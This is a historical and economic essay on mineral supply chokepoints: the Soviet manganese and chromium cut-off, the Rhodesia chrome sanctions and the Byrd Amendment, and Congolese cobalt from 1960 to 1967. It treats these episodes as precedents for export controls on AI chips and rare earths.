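# The Congo cobalt shock and the Soviet "Resource War" as precedents for export controls on AI chips and critical minerals

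## How a concentrated supply becomes leverage

The Congo cobalt shock was a sudden rise in the price of cobalt, a metal used in jet engines, magnets and batteries, after a 1978 invasion of the mining province of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The "Resource War" was a claim American politicians and officers made soon afterwards that the Soviet Union meant to deny minerals to the West. Both episodes have become precedents in a newer dispute over China's export controls on rare earths, a family of metals used in strong magnets, and American export controls on the processors that train and run AI models. In each case, a few suppliers dominate one stage of production and many buyers depend on it. Does control of such a stage let a country coerce others, and if so, for how long?

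A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain that one country or a few firms dominate and that buyers cannot quickly replace. Although the term is fairly new in economics, the idea is ancient. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), which models trade dependence mathematically, retells a story from the Guanzi, an old Chinese treatise on statecraft. The state of Qi bought up the weapons of its rival Hengshan until Hengshan's people stopped farming to make more. Qi then cornered the supply of grain, which Hengshan no longer grew for itself. Qi had to create this dependence, whereas modern chokepoints have more often come from geology, cheap processing or a technical lead.

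### Stages, by-products and prices

The upstream stages of a supply chain, such as mining, refining and toolmaking, supply the downstream stages that make parts and finished goods. A halt upstream stops work downstream unless someone has stocks or a replacement, so a cheap input can matter far more than its price suggests. According to *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a disruption is powerful when it hits a good that one country nearly monopolises and that takes little labour to make, but that goes into products employing many people in the target country.

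Different countries may dominate different stages of the same supply chain. Shedd, McCullough and Bleiwas of the US Geological Survey traced these stages for cobalt in *Global trends affecting the supply security of cobalt* (Mining Engineering, 2017). Congo mined half of the world's cobalt in 2015. China mined about 6 per cent, but its share of world refining capacity had risen from 3 per cent in 2000 to about 40 per cent. American factories thus came to depend on Congo for mining and on China for refining, and the Chinese refineries got most of their feed from Congo.

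Most cobalt is also a by-product of mining for other metals. In 2015, copper mines yielded an estimated 43 per cent of it and nickel mines 44 per cent, while Bou-Azzer in Morocco, the only modern mechanised mine worked mainly for cobalt, yielded about 2 per cent. A high cobalt price does not lead companies to open copper mines, so it adds little supply in the short run, except from artisanal miners, who dig by hand and respond closely to the price, and from firms that rework old slag heaps.

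Such a metal has two prices. A dominant supplier announces a producer price for its contract customers, while other lots sell at the spot price on the open market. In a shortage, the supplier may keep charging contract customers close to the producer price but ration how much each can buy. Customers who need more then compete for the little metal available on the open market, which drives the spot price far above the producer price. The best-known figure for the 1978 shock, a rise from $18 to $99 a kilogram in seven months, refers to the spot price and overstates what customers with good contracts paid.

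Governments stockpile materials in case of war or a break in supply. *Minerals at War*, a history from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, dates the first formal American stockpile to 1939, when Congress authorised $100 million for it. The history criticises Washington for repeatedly relying on stockpiles while neglecting the processing plants and expertise needed to turn ore into something a factory can use. A stockpile can cover a shortage only for a time, so its value depends on what the government does before it runs out.

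### Measuring concentration

The usual yardstick of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To compute it, take each supplier's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the squares. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page works the sum for four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent:

30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which measures market concentration, ranges from close to zero for a market with many small, equal sellers to 10,000 for a market with only one. American competition agencies now generally treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

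The index can measure concentration among countries as well as firms. In Mining Engineering, Shedd and her co-authors put mined cobalt at about 2,700 in 2015. Congo's half of the market accounts for 2,500 of those points (50 squared), so the index mostly reflects Congo's share.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is a decent first measure of leverage, but little more. A market for paper cups could score 9,000 without giving the dominant supplier any leverage. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists other factors that determine a chokepoint's strength: the cost of switching, the time a new supplier needs to qualify, the size of inventories, and the time needed to build new capacity.

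### Why a small shortfall causes a large price rise

How much a lost shipment raises the price depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one per cent. For a metal such as cobalt, this elasticity is small in the short run. A jet engine maker needs a certain alloy, the alloy is a minor part of the engine's cost, and certifying a different one is slow and expensive. The price therefore has to rise until users with less need for the metal stop buying it.

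Suppose that *e* is constant, so that the quantity buyers want is proportional to P^(−e), where P is the price. Now let supply fall by a fraction *s* and stay there. The price must rise until buyers want only 1 − s of what they bought before:

(P₁ / P₀)^(−e) = 1 − s, and therefore P₁ / P₀ = (1 − s)^(−1/e)

With a 10 per cent shortfall and e = 0.1, the price multiplies by 0.9^(−10), or about 2.9. With e = 0.3 it multiplies by about 1.4. The same sum for other values shows how sharply the answer bends:

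| Shortfall | e = 0.1 | e = 0.3 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 times | 1.2 times | 1.05 times |
| 10% | 2.9 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 20% | 9.3 times | 2.1 times | 1.25 times |

A supplier's leverage depends on the elasticity *e*, which nobody knows precisely. *Understanding market sensitivity* (2025) estimates elasticities of supply and demand for 74 minerals. To advise on which minerals belong on the official US critical minerals list, the US Geological Survey (USGS) uses such elasticities to compute prices and quantities after a trade disruption.

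The formula leaves out panic buying, inventories and new supply. Frightened customers order more than they use just when supply is short. If they try to add 5 per cent of their normal purchases to their stocks during a 10 per cent shortfall, the price at *e* = 0.1 rises to 4.7 times its original level instead of 2.9. If releases from inventories cover half of the same shortfall, the price rises to only 1.7 times its original level. If the remaining producers raise output by *h* per cent for every 1 per cent rise in price, the exponent becomes −1/(*e* + *h*), and even a modest *h* of 0.2 lowers the multiple from 2.9 to 1.4. The formula is a fair guide to the first few months of a shortage but a bad one by the fifth year, because both *e* and *h* grow as users redesign their products and prospectors find ore.

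### Four things that pass for "using" a chokepoint

People say that a country "used" its hold on a mineral when they may mean any of four quite different events.

A disruption is a loss of supply that nobody ordered as a way to put pressure on buyers. For example, the Ural Mountains supplied roughly 95 per cent of the world's platinum in the early 1900s. Russian exports shrank sharply when revolution came in 1917, but no one in Russia was using the shortage to bargain with buyers. According to CSIS, the United States scrambled for other sources, and President Woodrow Wilson restricted the metal's use in jewellery.

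A supplier may also raise its price and keep selling to every buyer, seeking money without demanding a change of policy. A disruption elsewhere often gives it the chance to do this.

Withholding is a refusal to sell, meant to raise the price or change what another government does. During the platinum shortage, the United States turned to Colombia, the second-largest producer. The talks faltered when American officials learned that the Colombian government intended to set up a state monopoly and extract concessions over American shipping. The war ended before it became clear whether this plan would have worked.

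Withholding supply to raise revenue benefits a country's competitors more than the country itself. Suppose a country with half of the world market holds back a fifth of its sales, removing 10 per cent of world supply. If the price elasticity of demand, *e*, is 0.3, the price rises by 42 per cent and the country's revenue by 14 per cent. Competitors that haven't cut their sales earn 42 per cent more. Once buyers have adapted and *e* has risen to 1, the same cut reduces the country's revenue by 11 per cent, while its competitors still earn more than they did before the cut.

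When exporters need permission case by case, a government can slow supply, restore it, or refuse one customer while serving another, all without announcing a ban. If applicants have to name the buyer and the purpose, the government also learns who wants the material and why. From July 1940, well before the United States entered the war, the Roosevelt administration required licences to export critical minerals, and violators faced fines of up to $10,000 or prison.

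Determining which of the four took place requires evidence of what the supplier's government ordered and what it asked for in return. A price spike is not enough.

### Hirschman: dependence as power

The German-born economist Albert Hirschman published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* in 1945, with Nazi Germany's recent trade with its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe in mind. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) still uses the book as its main historical reference.

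Hirschman distinguished two ways that trade adds to a country's power. Through what he called the supply effect, imports strengthen a country directly by giving it fuel, metals and machines it could use in a war. The influence effect comes from the ability to stop trading. A partner that gains a lot from the trade, and would find it slow and painful to rearrange its economy without it, will give something up to keep the trade going. Hirschman added that exporters and workers who live off the trade will lobby their government to stay on good terms with the other country.

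Leverage comes from the difference in how much each side depends on the trade. The same trade may be 2 per cent of a large country's total and 40 per cent of a small one's, in which case only the small country has to fear a break. A state that wants influence therefore benefits from steering its trade towards small partners. Hirschman also built an index of how far a country's trade depended on a few partners, which is closely related to the concentration index that now carries his name.

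Recent theory defines this leverage more precisely. According to *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, a country has substantial power over another when it can disrupt a single supply chain on which the other's output depends heavily, while its own production is spread across other chains. *Economic Power in International Trade* attributes dependence to trade flows that buyers cannot replace. It finds that the trade balance is a poor indicator of power, since a country can run a large surplus and still be the weaker party.

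In 1951, India had a scarce material that the United States wanted, but its own need for food was more urgent. It had banned exports of radioactive materials in 1948, which cut the United States off from a leading source of thorium for its nuclear work. After severe food shortages struck India, Congress approved two million tons of grain on condition that the deal include a clause on strategic materials. India handed over 500 tons of monazite, a thorium-bearing mineral, alongside a $190 million food loan.

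### Farrell and Newman: control of the hub

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that studying countries in pairs overlooks the networks through which global business runs. These networks tend to grow lopsided because new members join where most members already are, where connections are most useful and costs are lowest. Nearly everyone then has to pass through a few hubs. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, and governments later discover that they can use them as leverage.

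A government with authority over a hub can read the information that flows through it and can cut an adversary off from it. Farrell and Newman call the first ability the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch every inmate, and the second the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, summarizes the theory as an actor exploiting its position in an embedded network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

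To turn its position into leverage, a state also needs laws and agencies that can compel the firms at the hub. The main evidence comes from comparing financial messaging with the internet. Banks in more than 200 countries send payment instructions through a single Belgian-based cooperative called SWIFT, and the United States and its allies could use it both to monitor others and to shut them out. On the internet, Washington could monitor on an enormous scale but had no institutions that could order American companies to shut other countries out. The European Union had SWIFT on its own soil but lacked an agency like the US Treasury's sanctions office to make full use of it.

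Farrell and Newman write that their hub theory probably doesn't cover commodities that have a significant number of suppliers and need no network infrastructure. They give oil as an example of a market with no single point of control. This suggests that Hirschman is the better guide to ores and metals, at least where several countries mine them, since a tonne of cobalt is the same metal whoever sells it. The hub theory fits better where everyone relies on one firm's tools, software or standards, because a government can then write an extraterritorial rule, one that also claims to cover goods made abroad with its country's materials or technology. Refining doesn't fit neatly under either theory, because it is an ordinary industrial process but a single country may do nearly all of it.

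Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, offers a practical test that borrows from both theories. A true chokepoint requires a near monopoly held by one country or a close alliance, no short-term substitutes, and the ability to hurt the target much more than oneself. American tariffs on Canada fail the last condition. Canada sends more than 75 per cent of its exports to the United States and cannot easily redirect them, but one estimate put the cost of a 25 per cent tariff at about $700 per American household, and Washington soon exempted most Canadian goods.

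### The lever wears out

The main objection to this argument is that using a chokepoint leads buyers to look for ways around it. Farrell and Newman raise this objection themselves. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's submarine telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. A century later, when the United States moved to cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE off from its suppliers, China began a major rethink of its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Fishman adds that countries also learn from seeing others targeted. China started building its own payment system after watching what American sanctions did to Russia in 2014.

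Clayton and colleagues estimate that a dominant country's power rises disproportionately as its share of an input approaches 100 per cent, so buyers could get much of their security from modest diversification. The price formula shows roughly why. At e = 1, losing a supplier with 90 per cent of the market multiplies the price by ten, losing one with 80 per cent multiplies it by five, and losing one with 50 per cent doubles it. Cutting the dominant supplier's share from 90 to 80 per cent therefore halves the price multiple. The assumption of constant elasticity is unreliable over so wide a range, but the shape of the relationship is right. For the same reason, Clayton and colleagues argue, a dominant country can gain by committing itself to limited coercion, since partners who feel safe have less reason to leave.

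By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints and industrial policy, describes concentrated control of the inputs to a general-purpose technology as a durable form of power that tends to entrench itself. Farrell and Newman likewise think that networks lock in their members until staying is worse for them than leaving.

Much of this disagreement is about how long it takes to escape dependence on a supplier, which varies enormously. When China curbed exports of medical masks in early 2020, the United States was importing about three-quarters of its masks from there, and shortages were acute. Within a year, American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. A typical rare-earth mine, however, takes nine years to reach production, according to Fishman. A government that wants one quick concession needs its leverage to last only through the negotiation,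 but keeping a rival's industry behind requires leverage that survives everything the rival can build in the meantime, which is much harder. A government that wants to deter may do best by never using its leverage.

### Six questions for any case

Comparing a war in an African mining region with export licensing in Beijing or Washington is useful only if we ask the same questions about both, and six questions are enough.

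1. Who stopped the supply, and why? The answer separates a disruption from the deliberate acts.
2. What share did the supplier hold, and at which stage? Half of the world's ore and 90 per cent of its refining are different kinds of hold.
3. What happened to price and quantity? A price can soar while deliveries barely fall, if buyers panic.
4. How did buyers adapt? They may draw on a stockpile, recycle, find other mines, or turn to substitution, which means replacing the material or redesigning a product to need less of it.
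5. How did people evade the limits? The usual method is diversion: moving controlled goods to a forbidden buyer through a third country or a false customer.
6. What did the holder of the chokepoint gain or lose? Here a concession, a few good years of revenue and a permanently smaller market may all belong in the same account.

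## Chromium and manganese: the Soviet cut-off of 1948–49 and the sanctions on Rhodesia

In late 1948 the Soviet Union sharply reduced its shipments of manganese and chromium ore to the United States. Steelmakers need manganese for nearly all steel, and chromium keeps stainless steel from rusting. The reduction is the one clear case of the Soviet Union withholding minerals from a Western country, and so the only real precedent for later American fears that it planned to do so on a larger scale. In the 1960s the United Nations told buyers worldwide to stop purchasing chromium from Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. Neither embargo worked as intended, and the second led American steelmakers to buy Soviet ore again.

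### The cut-off

Washington imposed the first restrictions. According to a history from the State Department's Office of the Historian, Secretary of Commerce Averell Harriman announced on 26 March 1948 that an interdepartmental committee was working out policy on exports that could add to Soviet war potential. The Soviet blockade of West Berlin began that June. By December American intelligence was following the ore trade. The Roosevelt Institute for American Studies' *CIA Research Report Soviet Union 1946 1976* (2021) lists three memos dated 10 December, two on manganese and chrome exports and one on the effects of the blockade.

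The Soviet Union sharply cut its deliveries of manganese ore to the United States but did not ban them completely. Norwood Melcher of the US Bureau of Mines, whose remarks appear in the American Institute of Mining, Metallurgical, and Petroleum Engineers' *Manganese* (1952), put deliveries in 1949 at 20 per cent of those in 1948. A few shipments arrived in 1950, and by 1951 the trade had almost ended. Western Europe continued to receive a little over 100,000 tons a year, so accounts of an embargo on the whole of the West are too broad.

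The Greymouth Evening Star's *America Permits Export of Oil Plant to Soviet* (1949), a New York dispatch in a New Zealand newspaper, described an "unofficial embargo" in retaliation for the American ban on industrial machinery. The Soviet state ran all of the country's foreign trade and could refuse to sell without publishing a rule, so its purpose has to be partly inferred. A shortage at home does not explain the fall in shipments well, at least after the first year. The CIA estimated that Soviet mines produced 3.5 million tons of manganese ore in 1950, more than their pre-war peak, yet shipments to the United States kept shrinking.

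The retaliation briefly seemed to be working. In September 1949 the Commerce Department approved the export of $500,000 worth of oilfield machinery to the Soviet Union, and traders heard that 40,000 tons of Russian manganese and chrome ore were on their way to American ports. The New York Times took the approval as the first tangible sign of a thaw in trade. But Washington kept tightening its controls over the following years and, as the CIA recorded, negotiated similar limits on exports from Western Europe, so the retaliation failed if Moscow's aim was to get the controls lifted.

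### How much did the United States depend on Soviet ore?

In *No Crisis*, a lecture given in South Africa, the political scientist Michael Shafer (1983) said that the Soviet Union supplied 31 per cent of the manganese, 47 per cent of the chromium and 57 per cent of the platinum that the United States consumed in 1948. He gave no source for these figures, and some are more reliable than others.

The manganese figure is sound. Melcher's own figure was 34 per cent of imports, and the United States mined very little manganese. CSIS also gives a third of American demand.

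For chromium, however, CSIS puts the Soviet share at only a quarter of demand, about half of Shafer's figure. The two figures may cover different grades of ore. Steelmakers, chemical companies and makers of furnace bricks each used different grades, and the Soviet share of the ore that went into steel could well have been higher than its share of the total. Without a breakdown by grade, the safest estimate is between a quarter and a half.

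The platinum figure has the least support. Neither CSIS nor the 1949 dispatch includes platinum in the cut-off. Soviet sales of platinum, manganese and chrome revived in late 1953, which suggests an earlier lull in platinum sales but does not establish the American share.

### Replacing the ore

The Soviet Union had supplied 34 per cent of American manganese imports, so losing four-fifths of its shipments removed about 27 per cent of the total. In a closed market with a price elasticity of 0.3, an unreplaced loss of that size would nearly triple the price. But American manganese imports rose by about 290,000 short tons in 1949, because India, South Africa and the Gold Coast (now Ghana) sent more than enough to fill the gap, and rose by about the same amount again in 1950.

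A large mine and its railway take more than a year to build, so most of the extra ore in 1949 must have come from existing mines. American buyers had also replaced Soviet ore before. In the 1930s they got about 40 per cent of their imported manganese from the Soviet Union, and when that ore disappeared from world markets during the Second World War, they turned to Africa, Latin America and India. Soviet ore returned in 1945, but the other suppliers were still available in 1948.

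Melcher described the difficulties of replacing Soviet supplies. India's railways had not recovered from the war, and South African mines could not get enough railway wagons, even after American firms lobbied the railway authority on their behalf. Steel companies also used less manganese. They normally added it to steel as ferromanganese, an alloy containing 78 per cent manganese, but in 1951 they made millions of tons of steel with a weaker grade. The steel was just as good but cost somewhat more to make, because workers had to handle more material and remove more carbon.

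The United States turned to Turkey and the Philippines for chromium. By 1952, those two countries, together with South Africa and Southern Rhodesia, supplied more than 85 per cent of American imports of chromite, the only commercial ore of chromium (Eadie, 1997, *Pattern of International Trade in Chromite and Ferrochromium*).

CSIS calls the effects of the cut-off "immediate and significant", while Shafer saw no serious disruption even when the United States rearmed for the Korean War. The tonnages fit Shafer's account better. The 1949 recession helped by reducing American demand for steel. Imports still rose, which suggests that much of the extra ore went into stocks.

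It is harder to say how far the cut-off built up new competitors over the longer run, because the Korean War began in June 1950. Within months Congress voted $2.9 billion for emergency stockpile purchases, and according to CSIS the value of the stockpile rose from $1.15 billion in 1949 to $4.02 billion in 1952. Washington also paid for a plant in Minnesota to process low-grade manganese ore, and American and World Bank loans financed railways, ports and power supplies for the mines abroad. A manganese mine that opened in India in 1952 may have opened because of the missing Soviet ore, American rearmament or stockpile purchases that would have happened anyway. Only the replacement of Soviet ore in 1949 clearly predates the war, and it relied on older mines.

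### What Moscow lost

The United States bought nearly 1.2 million tons of Soviet manganese ore in about four years from March 1945. In February 1947 a Soviet trade journal pointed out how much future Soviet manganese exports depended on American buyers. Giving up those buyers did little harm to the mines, since the growing Soviet steel industry used most of their output, but it cost the state foreign currency it needed for imported machinery.

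That need led Moscow to offer the West manganese again. Its grain sales to Britain fell from $101 million in 1952 to about $10 million in 1953, and it began looking for other things to sell. It promised Western European countries more than 300,000 tons of manganese ore, about 6 per cent of its estimated 1953 output, and offers also reached the United States. In Hirschman's terms, Moscow had misjudged which side the cut-off would hurt more. The United States had depended on the Soviet Union for a third of its manganese but needed only a year to replace it.

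In the 1980s, Hans Landsberg and Kent Price concluded in Resources, the magazine of the American research institute Resources for the Future, that the embargo led to new mines in India and elsewhere and deprived the Soviet Union of its world markets without changing American policy. This is broadly persuasive for manganese, although the Korean War was also partly responsible for the new mines.

NATO's *Chromium* (1963), a confidential note for the alliance's economic advisers, reported that Soviet-bloc exports of chrome ore were growing again. Competing producers alleged dumping, meaning sales at unfairly low prices, and feared that their mines would close. By 1970 the Soviet Union supplied more than half of American chrome ore imports. A seller that drives its customers away can win them back if it is willing to undercut their new suppliers. The Soviet Union also benefited from the United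 Nations sanctions on Rhodesia, a competing supplier.

### The sanctions on Rhodesia

In November 1965, Ian Smith's white minority government declared Southern Rhodesia independent of Britain. The UN Security Council imposed mandatory sanctions in December 1966, barring member states from buying Rhodesian chromium, among other goods. In this case the buyers cut off the trade, hoping that the lost revenue would force a change of government.

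The ban cut off an unusual source of chromium-rich chromite, Rhodesia's Great Dyke, which is a long band of igneous rock. Eadie explains that virtually all other such ore came from irregular pockets like those in the Ural Mountains, while the vast South African deposits held ore with much more iron. Steelmakers in the 1960s wanted the high-chromium ore. With Rhodesia closed to them, their main alternatives were the Soviet Union and Turkey, and American companies bought heavily from the Soviet Union. They also had less bargaining power over the price, since they could no longer threaten to buy from Rhodesia.

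Buyers in other countries were less strict. Rhodesia had no coast, so its ore travelled by rail through South Africa or Mozambique, which was a Portuguese colony at the time. Neither South Africa nor Portugal enforced the sanctions. A trader could ship Rhodesian ore with papers naming South Africa or Mozambique as its origin, and a customer who wanted the ore had little reason to question the papers.

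The composition of the ore offered some check on this kind of diversion, which has also been a problem for the controls on AI chips. Ore high in chromium and low in iron ought to have looked odd in a cargo labelled South African. But the check was useless once a smelter had mixed ores from several mines or turned them into ferrochromium, the alloy that steelmakers add to molten steel. For example, Japan smelted mostly imported ore and sold ferrochromium abroad. An American importer could know that the alloy came from Japan without knowing where its chromium had been mined.

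### The Byrd Amendment

American companies that obeyed the sanctions were thus buying from their country's main adversary, while foreign competitors could get Rhodesian ore under another name. Senator Harry Byrd Jr. of Virginia sought to change this with an amendment that became Section 503 of a military procurement bill. It barred the President from prohibiting imports of a strategic material from a non-communist country while the law allowed imports of the same material from a communist one. The amendment did not mention Rhodesia, but because Soviet chrome ore was legal, the President could no longer ban Rhodesian ore. The Senate approved the measure on 6 October 1971 and the House on 10 November, and President Nixon signed it a week later.

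Its supporters argued that the United States should not depend on the Soviet Union for a metal it needed for weapons. The country did depend on Soviet chrome, but a government review in June 1971 had found more in the stockpile than the country required, so arms factories could have kept running for a long time after a second Soviet cut-off. Critics suspected that sympathy for Smith's government mattered as much as security. They also objected that Congress had broken a binding treaty obligation, which *The U.S. Congress and the Rhodesian Chrome Issue* called "one of the most shameful episodes" in recent American foreign policy.

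Opponents of the amendment spent years trying to repeal it. When the House took up repeal in September 1975, Representative Richard Ichord recommended to his colleagues a pamphlet opposing repeal from a group he believed represented stainless steel producers (Congressional Record, 1975). The repeal failed. In White House memos two months later, Connor and Friedersdorf discussed reviving the issue and persuading members to switch their votes (*Rhodesian Chrome*, 1975).

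Senator Dick Clark, who wanted to repeal the Byrd Amendment, argued that the United States bought little Rhodesian chromium. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly replied in *The Byrd Amendment* that the country relied on it much more than that, and that an embargo would leave steelmakers dependent on South Africa and the Soviet Union.

Clark was right about the ore: Rhodesia had only a minor share of the American market by 1977, according to Resources' *US Mineral Dependence*. But the ore figures exclude chromium imported as alloy. The US International Trade Commission's *Low-Carbon Ferrochromium Imports Not Causing Serious Injury* lists Rhodesia, South Africa and Japan as the main foreign sources of low-carbon ferrochromium in 1976, when such imports were worth about $55 million.

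Congress restored the ban in March 1977 and this time tried to address relabelling. *Public Law 95-12* (1977) required certificates of origin for imported steel products containing chromium, to keep out Rhodesian chromium that had been made into steel in other countries. The rule made evasion harder, but it still depended on foreign sellers' paperwork.

By then steelmakers had less need for Rhodesian or Soviet ore. They had adopted argon-oxygen decarburisation (AOD), in which they blow argon and oxygen through molten steel to burn off carbon while keeping most of the chromium. This let them use cheaper alloys made from South Africa's high-iron ore. By 1975 South Africa was replacing the Soviet Union, Rhodesia and Turkey as the main American supplier. The new process had thus reduced American dependence on Soviet chromium, which was the official aim of the Byrd Amendment.

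Only half of Schlafly's warning therefore came true. South Africa's share of American chromite imports rose from about 40 per cent in 1976 to 54 per cent in 1977, then fell to 40 per cent in 1978. The feared return to dependence on the Soviet Union did not happen. Finland had become a significant supplier, with 10 per cent of American imports in 1976.

Smith's government eventually gave way to majority rule. Landsberg and Price thought that the sanctions had "little or no effect on the outcome". The chromium trade makes that plausible but is not enough to settle the question, because chromium was only one of Rhodesia's exports and a guerrilla war was wearing the government down at the same time. Sanctions can also do harm even when they are evaded, since a seller who has to hide where its ore comes from must usually accept a lower price and pay middlemen to disguise its origin.

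## Congo's cobalt from independence to nationalisation, 1960–1967

The 1978 cobalt shock happened in Zaire, which had been independent since 30 June 1960, though people sometimes describe it as a crisis in the Belgian Congo, the former colony. Buyers had already had reason to worry about Congolese cobalt twice in the 1960s, first when the mining province of Katanga seceded and later when the government seized the company that ran the mines. The secession hardly affected cobalt output. The seizure stopped shipments for some weeks, and the government found that it could neither staff the huge mining industry it now owned nor sell its metal without Belgian help.

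### Who controlled the ore

Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a Belgian company founded in 1906, mined all of Congo's cobalt. The cobalt came from copper ore, mostly from two open pits near Kolwezi. The U.S. Tariff Commission, which surveyed the industry in 1962, put Congo's 1960 output at 18.1 million pounds (about 8,200 tonnes), or 54 per cent of production outside the communist countries. The next largest producer, the Federation of Rhodesia and Nyasaland, had 12 per cent. Congo's share of world output was somewhat lower, because the Soviet Union also mined cobalt, in unknown amounts.

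The company refined part of its cobalt in Katanga and sent the rest to Belgium as a crude alloy to be refined. It also had a refinery at Niagara Falls in the United States until 1957, when it abandoned the plant as obsolete. A Belgian affiliate, Société Générale des Minerais (SGM), sold all the metal and charged the same price at every major port. Other producers generally followed that price.

The new state stood to inherit control of Union Minière, because the colony owned two-thirds of the Comité Spécial du Katanga, which managed the province's land and mining rights and held 56 per cent of the company. But Belgium dissolved the Comité three days before independence. According to Van den Borre (2023), who worked from company archives, the Belgians feared that a Congolese government would use the Comité to control the companies in which it held shares. Congo eventually received 40 per cent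 of Union Minière, which made it the largest shareholder, but Belgian and British investors held the rest and the directors in Brussels continued to run the company. The most powerful Belgian investor was Société Générale de Belgique, a holding company that controlled a huge share of the Congolese economy (Declercq, 2023).

### The Katanga secession

In July 1960, less than two weeks after independence, the provincial leader Moïse Tshombe declared Katanga a separate state. Union Minière supported him and paid its taxes to his government instead of the central one. In 1955, the company's taxes, duties and dividends had brought the colonial state about 3.5 billion Belgian francs, or $69 million at the official rate of 50 francs to the dollar. The central government was still claiming unpaid taxes when it seized the company more than six years after the secession began.

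Union Minière closed its uranium mine in Katanga in April 1960, when the commercially useful ore ran out, as Jabulani notes in *Money Screams in Katanga*, a 1967 polemic against the company. By then, Katanga's main exports were copper and cobalt. *Proxy Wars During the Cold War* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) nevertheless attributes the US and Soviet interventions in Congo mainly to Katanga's uranium.

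The mines kept working after independence, and *Katanga* (1962), a report for American mining engineers, describes operations as normal. Fighting between United Nations and Katangese forces in late 1961 killed people, damaged installations and forced shutdowns, but the company's results for the year were only slightly below normal. The company could also export its metal without crossing territory held by the central government, because a railway ran west from Katanga through Angola, then a Portuguese colony, to the port of Lobito.

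The table combines the Tariff Commission's figures for output and stocks with average prices from Shedd, in *Cobalt*.

| Year | Congo's cobalt output (million lb) | Output outside communist countries (million lb) | Average US price per lb | US government stocks at year end (million lb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 17.9 | 31.8 | $2.03 | 72.0 |
| 1958 | 14.3 | 29.2 | $2.00 | 82.8 |
| 1959 | 18.6 | 34.6 | $1.77 | 90.9 |
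| 1960 | 18.1 | 33.6 | $1.54 | 97.0 |
| 1961 | 18.5 | 32.2 | $1.50 | 97.0 |

Congo's cobalt output fell by 2.5 per cent in 1960 and rose by 2 per cent in 1961. It had fallen by 20 per cent in 1958, when Belgium still ruled the country and there was no war. American factories used 18 per cent less cobalt that year.

The price did not rise either. It dropped to $1.50 a pound in March 1960, before independence, and averaged exactly $1.50 in every year from 1961 to 1964, a period that includes the final months of the secession, which ended in January 1963. These are producer prices, which Union Minière's sales agent largely set, and they could have hidden some rationing. But a seller running short of metal would have had little reason to keep its price at the lowest level since 1947.

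American cobalt imports halved, from 21.3 million pounds in 1959 to 10.6 million in 1961, mainly because Washington had stopped buying for its stockpile. It added 8.1 million pounds to the stockpile in 1959 and only 26,000 in 1961. American factories used almost as much cobalt as before.

### Why there was no shortage

Nobody fighting over Katanga had much to gain from closing the mines. Tshombe's government depended on revenue from them, and the central government wanted to recover a working industry. That may be the main reason production held up. Even a serious loss of output would have been manageable, because cobalt was in surplus worldwide.

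Mines outside the communist countries produced 32.2 million pounds in 1961, while consumption had averaged just under 24 million a year since 1956. Congo could have lost more than 40 per cent of its output before total production fell below that average. The price stayed at $1.50 a pound even though Cuba had seized a new American-owned nickel and cobalt operation in August 1960, which was designed to yield 4.4 million pounds of cobalt a year, about a quarter as much as Congo produced.

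At the end of 1961 the American stockpile held 97 million pounds of cobalt, enough to supply American industry for ten years or to replace Congo's entire output for five. The government's maximum target was 19 million pounds. If the Katangan mines had closed completely, the United States could have supplied its allies as well as its own factories for years, provided it was willing to release the metal.

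The United States had accumulated most of this cobalt under contracts from the 1950s, which also supported expensive mines at home. One mine in Idaho produced 6.4 million pounds, all for the government, at an average of about $2.28 a pound, and closed in 1959 when its contract ended. American mine output fell from 4.8 million pounds in 1958 to about 1.1 million in 1961, so the country entered the Congo crisis with plenty of cobalt in storage but little mining of its own.

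### Mobutu seizes the company

General Joseph-Désiré Mobutu took power in a coup in November 1965 and made economic independence a central aim. A law of May 1966 required companies that did most of their business in Congo to move their head offices there. A second law, in June, asserted the state's full rights over land and minerals. Union Minière now had to reapply for a concession it believed was valid until 1990.

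Talks went on through the autumn. The company expected to produce 9,000 tons of cobalt that year, according to a Financial Times report that Jabulani cites, so output was at least close to its 1961 level. The Congolese negotiators insisted that the head office move by the end of December. The company refused, and on 31 December the government expropriated its assets in Congo. A new state company, Gecomin, took them over. The CIA's *The Mess in the Congo* (1967), a note dated 5 January, warned that the seizure might soon require "new and far-reaching policy decisions" in Washington.

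Shipments and sales stopped. Time's *Congo About Face*, published early in 1967, links the halt to the company's decision to pull out. Whoever gave the order, the two sides were fighting over who owned the metal and who would be paid for it. Neither was demanding anything from the countries that used cobalt, so for those buyers the stoppage was closer to a disruption than to withholding.

Anyone who dealt with Gecomin also risked legal action by Union Minière. In a communiqué of 23 December, the company had reserved the right to defend its interests, and those of its shareholders and staff, by every legal means. The passage Van den Borre quotes doesn't mention buyers, so it was at most an indirect threat to them. But traders could easily see that if a foreign court decided the metal still belonged to Union Minière, a customer who had paid Gecomin might have to pay again or give up the cargo.

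There is little sign that cobalt users suffered. The average price rose 12 per cent, from $1.65 a pound in 1966 to $1.85 in 1967, and the seizure may have contributed. But the price had started rising in 1965 and was still $1.85 in 1968, long after the dispute over shipments had ended. In 1967 the American government also began selling large amounts of cobalt from its stockpile, and it continued until 1976, two years before the invasion of Zaire's mining province.

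### Six weeks of bargaining

Congo's position was much more urgent than its customers'. Copper and cobalt provided half of the country's revenue, according to Time, and the government had no other seller ready to take over.

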